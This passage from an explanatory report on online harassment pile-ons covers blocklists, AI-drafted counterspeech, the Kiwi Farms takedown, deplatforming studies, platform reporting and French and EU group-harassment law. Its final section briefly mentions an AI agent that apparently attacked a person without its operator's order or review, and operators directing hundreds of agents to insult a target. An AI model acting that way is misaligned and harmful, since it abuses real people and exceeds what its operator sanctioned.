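Shared blocklists work best against accounts that return. Most of the bots in the Twitch raids appeared in only one channel, so a list would often have added them too late. A blocklist could do more against the long-lived personas in the *Science* forecast, because the operator would lose the work put into each persona the list exposed. Lists also spread mistakes. If one volunteer adds someone unfairly, everyone who uses the list may stop seeing that person.

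### AI help for targets

bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech*, based on an expert workshop in Munich in February 2025, suggests that AI could also help people detect hate, decide whether to respond, write a reply and deal with the aftermath. According to the paper, this would probably help people most if they are unsure of themselves or have little experience with counterspeech. Unlike with automatic replies, a person still chooses whether to post anything.

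Lu and colleagues tested the writing step by having a language model choose a strategy, such as pointing out hypocrisy or appealing to empathy, and then write a short reply in a teenager's style. Three young adults compared these replies with what the teenagers had done in 100 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged the AI's replies more helpful in about 80% of cases, but usually thought the teenagers' own replies sounded more natural.

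The 80% figure warrants caution. The evaluators agreed only weakly at first (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and reached near-complete agreement after four meetings, so the final ratings are not three independent opinions. At most 41 of the 100 cases came from messages that human reviewers had labelled as harassment. The others came from the detector, and most of its flags were wrong in the earlier test, so many of the AI's replies may have answered teasing or ordinary arguments. No teenager received the replies during an attack, and no harasser read them, so the study can't show whether they would calm anyone down.

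A reply that works on one classmate may also be the wrong response to a crowd. During a pile-on, answering one participant can bring the accusation to new readers, so an assistant that always suggests a reply could make the pile-on worse. A useful assistant would sometimes advise the target to say nothing, and would consider how many people were attacking and how large their audiences were.

AI might help more with documenting and reporting abuse. Collective Shout reported to Australia's online safety regulator only a small fraction of the threats it received, and each complaint took a lot of work. An agent could take screenshots, record links, sort threats from insults and file complaints with the platform, so that the target or a friend only had to check the results. The target would have to read far less of the abuse, but the attack would shrink only if somebody acted on the complaints.

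## Removing organisers and prosecuting participants

Prompts, filters and counterspeech leave the organisers of an attack free to start another. The most thorough attempt to remove organisers targeted Kiwi Farms, a web forum whose users choose people to mock, collect information about them and often harass them.

### How attacks developed on Kiwi Farms

*Stoking the Flames*, a 2024 analysis of 231 threads on the forum, divides an attack into three phases. First, a user introduces a target with a story about what is wrong with them. Other users then approve or reject the story. If they approve it, they expand it. In at least 80% of the threads, the crowd added something new to the story, which kept the harassment going.

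On Kiwi Farms the crowd kept producing new accusations, unlike a pile-on in which thousands of people repeat the same one, so removing the person who started a thread would often have come too late. Requesting takedowns could also make things worse. In another 100 threads about such requests, the researchers found that users turned the requests into new material against the people who sent them.

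*Reverse engineering hate* (Fong-Jones, 2023), a presentation for a campaign against the forum, reports that users published targets' home addresses and identity numbers, named their relatives and colleagues, defaced photographs, made up stories, and contacted targets by email and telephone. It also reports three documented suicides among targets.

### The 2022 effort to take the forum offline

In August 2022 a forum member sent Canadian police a false report that a transgender activist had committed murders, and armed police went to her home. She started a campaign to make technology companies drop the forum, mainly Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic meant to knock them offline. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) used the forum's 10.1 million public posts, its Telegram channels and estimates of web traffic to track what happened.

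Cloudflare withdrew on 3 September, 12 days after the campaign began, citing an immediate threat to human life. A Russian competitor took over and withdrew two days later. Other companies followed, including some of the world's largest network operators. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another week in October. It was back by 30 October and ran with only short interruptions until the end of the year, when the data end.

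Posts, threads and visits settled at about half their earlier level. The paper gives two different figures for the fall in active users, about half and about 30%. Earlier measures had much less effect. When Visa, Mastercard and PayPal dropped the forum in 2016, its activity did not fall.

While the forum was down, many users moved to its Telegram channels, and most of them returned as soon as it reopened. They don't seem to have moved to its main rival, Lolcow Farm, where activity hardly changed. The publicity also attracted people: searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare withdrew, and about 1,500 apparently new users posted over the following months. For about their first two weeks, their posts were more than twice as toxic as was usual for the forum, but the toxicity then fell to the level of everyone else's.

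Vu and colleagues report that 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members, who had written about 80% of the posts. The takedown probably drove away a smaller share of casual users than 87%, because that group seems to include everyone who had posted occasionally since 2013, and many of them must have left years before Cloudflare acted.

Vu and colleagues had no data on what users did to people outside the forum, so it is unknown whether harassment also fell by half. It may have fallen by less if core members did most of the research and threatening. But casual readers matter too, because new participants come from that audience.

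The companies could also become targets. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek firm that issues security certificates, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates for the dark web. Its support staff then received threats. Harica postponed the decision the next day, though it attributed this to one polite message pointing out that the forum had almost nowhere else to get certificates.

The campaigners lost interest within weeks, while the forum's owner kept repairing it. Vu and colleagues think this may be the best result a takedown can achieve. They also think a government serving court orders on one company after another would take months to do what the companies did in days. Arresting the owner might work better, but he is hard to charge because he has publicly condemned swatting and other obvious crimes.

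Regulators face a similar problem with forums based abroad. 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in the United States to stop it from applying British law to them, and in September 2026 a judge dismissed the case because Ofcom has immunity as part of a foreign government. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America. Ofcom had fined 4chan £520,000 in March over age checks, risk assessment and terms of service, not harassment. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), 4chan's lawyer quotes Ofcom's chief executive telling MPs that if foreign courts intervened, Ofcom might at some point have to give up on recovering the money.

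### Removing one hub

Accounts with large followings can enlarge a pile-on, so a platform might achieve more by banning one of them than by banning hundreds of their followers. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examines 165 bans of 101 influencers. It compares people a platform had just banned with people a platform would ban later, which helps separate the effect of the ban from the behaviour that led to it.

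A year after an influencer was banned, Google searches for that person were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and views of the person's Wikipedia page were 43% lower. The margins of error are wide (46% to 75% for Google and 24% to 57% for Wikipedia), but attention clearly fell on both measures. Temporary bans also reduced attention. Bans for misinformation seem to have reduced it more than bans for other reasons, so the effect of a ban for harassment may be smaller than the average.

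If a ban cut a hub's audience by 63% and changed nothing else, the first wave in the earlier worked example would shrink from 1,000 participants to 370, and the total from 2,000 to 740. The study doesn't show this, because attention is only a proxy for harassment. Someone who searches for a banned influencer may be a fan, a critic or a journalist. An influencer could lose most of these people while the few thousand followers who join attacks move to Telegram and continue. Harassment might also fall while attention doesn't, if an influencer stays famous but moves to a site where the people they criticise have no accounts and are harder for followers to reach.

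There is less evidence about how followers behave. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jhaver and others, which found that after Twitter banned three influencers, their supporters posted less and became less toxic on the site. Other studies they cite found that people became more active and more toxic after moving from Twitter to Gab, a site with looser rules.

Reddit's mass ban of communities in 2020 had mixed effects on the users who stayed. According to *The Great Ban* (2024), their median toxicity fell, but most of the users whose behaviour changed a lot became more toxic. A follow-up, *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), found that the vast majority of the users who became more toxic did not post more often. Their hostility also did not win them more approval from other users. That is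 encouraging if people join attacks partly for praise, but these users' toxicity had not declined seven months later.

### What reinstatement on X could show

After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company restored many suspended accounts. Researchers can use these restorations to test whether banning a hub protects the people it used to attack. If it does, abuse of those people should rise when the hub returns.

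A researcher could list the people each hub had criticised before its suspension, then count abusive messages to them before and after the hub came back. Fixing the list in advance matters, because a returning hub will choose new targets who may already be in the news. The same counts for people criticised by hubs that stayed banned would provide a comparison:

effect of reinstatement = change in abuse for targets of restored hubs − change in abuse for targets of hubs still banned

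The result would mean little without that comparison. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed users who had posted hateful tweets and found that the hateful share of their posts quadrupled right after Musk bought Twitter. In a simple before-and-after count, some of that general rise would look like an effect of restoring the hubs. The comparison still doesn't rule out the possibility that X chose to restore accounts whose followers were already becoming more active.

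Some of the necessary data exist. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used a list of restored accounts to check its results. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) used about 12 million tweets, collected shortly before the restorations, from users active on both Twitter and the rival site Gettr. These data could help establish a baseline, but neither study measures abuse of people a restored hub had named. X's limits on data would also make that abuse difficult to study now.

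*I'll be back* (2021) found that restored accounts' tweets scored about the same on disgust and general sentiment as they had before suspension. This suggests that a suspension may not change how the suspended person writes, so a ban may help mainly while it lasts.

### What happens when users report harassment

Before a platform can suspend anyone, it has to notice the abuse and decide to act. The most detailed public record of that process is from November 2014, when Twitter let the non-profit Women, Action, and the Media pass on reports for priority review. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) analysed the three weeks of results.

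| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 811 |
| Genuine reports of harassment | 317 |
| Cases escalated to Twitter | 161 |
| Accounts suspended | 70 |
| Accounts warned | 18 |
| Accounts deleted | 1 |

Twitter acted in 89 of the 161 cases the non-profit escalated, or 55%. Reports from ordinary users probably led to action less often, because the non-profit had already discarded weak reports and Twitter gave its cases special attention. About two-thirds of the people who submitted genuine reports said someone had already told Twitter about the problem.

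Twitter was about 20 percentage points less likely to act on the publication of private information than on threats of violence. Matias and colleagues think this was because harassers often posted an address and deleted it before anyone could investigate. Twitter required a link as evidence and rejected screenshots, so a deleted post left the target with nothing to submit. Their report also describes people attacked by many accounts at once, who needed a way to report them all together. Ofcom was still recommending that feature 11 years later.

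There seems to be no recent equivalent of the 55% figure for harassment on X. The nearest figures concern illegal hate and terrorist content in Britain. In May 2026, X agreed to targets for reviewing user reports and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). Some organisations had told Ofcom they didn't know whether X had received their reports or acted on them. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that X met the review targets in its first quarter, but that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well it removed such content. Reviewing a report within hours doesn't ensure removal, because the platform can still wrongly decide to do nothing.

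Two court rulings may lead to better figures. Meta, X and TikTok failed to block Ofcom's demands for data on their moderation (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). In August, a judge dismissed X's challenge to a New York law that makes platforms disclose how they monitor harassment, among other things (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*, 2026).

### Criminal law aimed at groups

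Harassment laws, like the platform rules that Marwick criticised, usually assume one repeat offender and so do not cover most participants in a pile-on. France closed this gap in August 2018 by amending Article 222-33-2-2 of its Penal Code. A person can now be guilty of harassment after a single message if several people attack the same target under a plan or because one of them instigated it. People who send messages one after another without a plan can also be guilty, even if each sends only one, if they know that the messages add up to a repeated attack.

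The second situation closely matches a spontaneous pile-on. Prosecutors still have to show that the attack had the aim or effect of worsening the target's living conditions in a way that damaged their physical or mental health.

The best-known early test was the case of Mila, a French teenager who criticised Islam in crude terms in videos posted in January and November 2020. She received tens of thousands of hateful messages, including death threats, had to leave her school and lived under police protection. Thirteen people from different parts of France went on trial in Paris in June 2021 over messages sent after the second video, and several had written only one. The court convicted 11 and gave them suspended prison sentences of four to six months.

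On 5 January 2026, a Paris court convicted ten people of harassing Brigitte Macron, the president's wife, online. They had spread or joked about the false claim that she was born male, and some had compared her marriage to child abuse because of the couple's age difference. Most received suspended prison sentences of up to eight months. The court emphasised the posts' cumulative harm, the idea behind the 2018 rule.

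The European Union has adopted a similar offence in Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence. Article 7(b), on cyber harassment, covers group attacks, and the offence protects men as well as women.

| | French rule | Article 7(b) of the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Messages needed from each participant | One can be enough | No minimum stated |
| Connection between participants | A plan, instigation by one of them, or knowledge that the messages form a repeated attack | Acting "together with other persons" |
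| Type of conduct | Harassing words or behaviour, public or private | Publicly accessible threats or insults |
| Harm | Worse living conditions that damage the target's health, as aim or effect | Likely serious psychological harm |
| Maximum prison sentence | Normally two years if online | At least one year |
| Status | In force | Member states must comply by 14 June 2027 |

It is unclear whether "together with other persons" covers strangers who join without a plan. If national courts decide it requires coordination, the directive will apply to organised groups but not to most of the crowd. Another part of Article 7 covers people who publish someone's personal data to incite others to harm that person. That could apply to some of what Kiwi Farms users did, even if nobody in the resulting crowd could be identified.

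### Free-speech objections

Under a group offence, one person's guilt depends partly on what strangers do. An insult that would be legal on its own can become part of a crime because a thousand other people have also written. The usual defence of this is that French law punishes people only if they knew about the others. Someone who adds an insult beneath hundreds of death threats can hardly claim to have thought they were acting alone. The knowledge requirement works less well for private messages, because senders often can't see what others have sent. A court may then be tempted to assume that a sender knew about the others because the attack was widely known.

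A broad offence could also discourage legitimate criticism. People who object to a public figure's conduct can't control whether others object more crudely, so the cautious ones may say nothing. Both laws require real or likely harm to the target, which should protect most criticism of what someone said or did. But "insulting" is a broad word that could cover much satire.

The Macron case illustrates this worry, since the target was close to the head of state and some defendants said they had been joking. In July 2025, a French appeal court had acquitted two women of defaming her with the same rumour. A harassment charge can therefore succeed where a defamation charge over the same claim fails. That is defensible, because the two offences protect different things, but it gives prominent people another way to pursue critics. Dropping the harassment offence would also harm free speech, as Mila's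 case shows, because she was a private person whom the crowd punished for expressing an opinion.

The objection is strongest when someone has written one rude message with no threat, private information or call for others to join. Prosecutors could decline those cases and still charge many of the people who do the most harm.

Removing a whole forum also silences members who have harassed nobody. Cloudflare initially argued that it should respond to court orders instead of popular opinion, and that dropping a customer over lawful content would set a bad precedent. Private companies can choose their customers, but so few offer protection like Cloudflare's that their choices can decide whether a controversial site survives. Vu and colleagues support action against forums like Kiwi Farms in principle, but they doubt that closing a community over one member's crime could be proportionate under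 European human rights law. They also point out that a takedown must be effective to count as necessary.

### Whether prosecutions deter anyone

No study appears to have measured whether the French rule makes people less likely to join a pile-on. The Macron convictions show that some people still took part after the Mila verdicts, but not how many others decided against it.

The deterrent effect of prosecution is probably small. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, and the chance here is tiny. If 10,000 people had attacked Mila, the 13 defendants would be about one in 770 of them. Many participants also think they are in the right, or act within seconds, so they are unlikely to consider the law first.

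But even a weak effect could be useful, since a 5% cut in the joining rate would shrink the total in the worked example by nearly 10%. Researchers could look for one by comparing French-speaking users in France with those in Belgium and Switzerland before and after a widely reported verdict. They would need to know where users live, and the verdict might provoke a new wave of attacks on the target.

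### When a participant is an AI agent

An AI agent can't be a defendant under these laws, so a prosecutor would look for a person who used it. If an operator orders 500 agents to insult someone, the case is fairly simple once investigators have traced the accounts. The operator has in effect sent 500 messages. This is repeated conduct by one person, which the ordinary offence could cover without a special rule for groups.

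An operator like MJ Rathbun's, who said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, is harder to prosecute. The EU offence requires intention and the French rule on unplanned attacks requires knowledge, so carelessness alone probably satisfies neither. Prosecutors would have a better case if the operator learned of the attack and let the agent continue. Otherwise, the target might have to sue for damages, where negligence can be enough. The company that made the model is even less likely to be prosecuted unless it knew about the attack and meant to help.

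Agents could also complicate the prosecution of people who join their attacks. The French rule refers to several persons. Suppose a man sends one insult to a target who is already receiving hundreds, all from one operator's agents. A court could count the man and the operator as two persons, but it would still have to decide whether he knew he was joining a repeated attack. He probably did, even if he wrongly believed hundreds of people were behind it.
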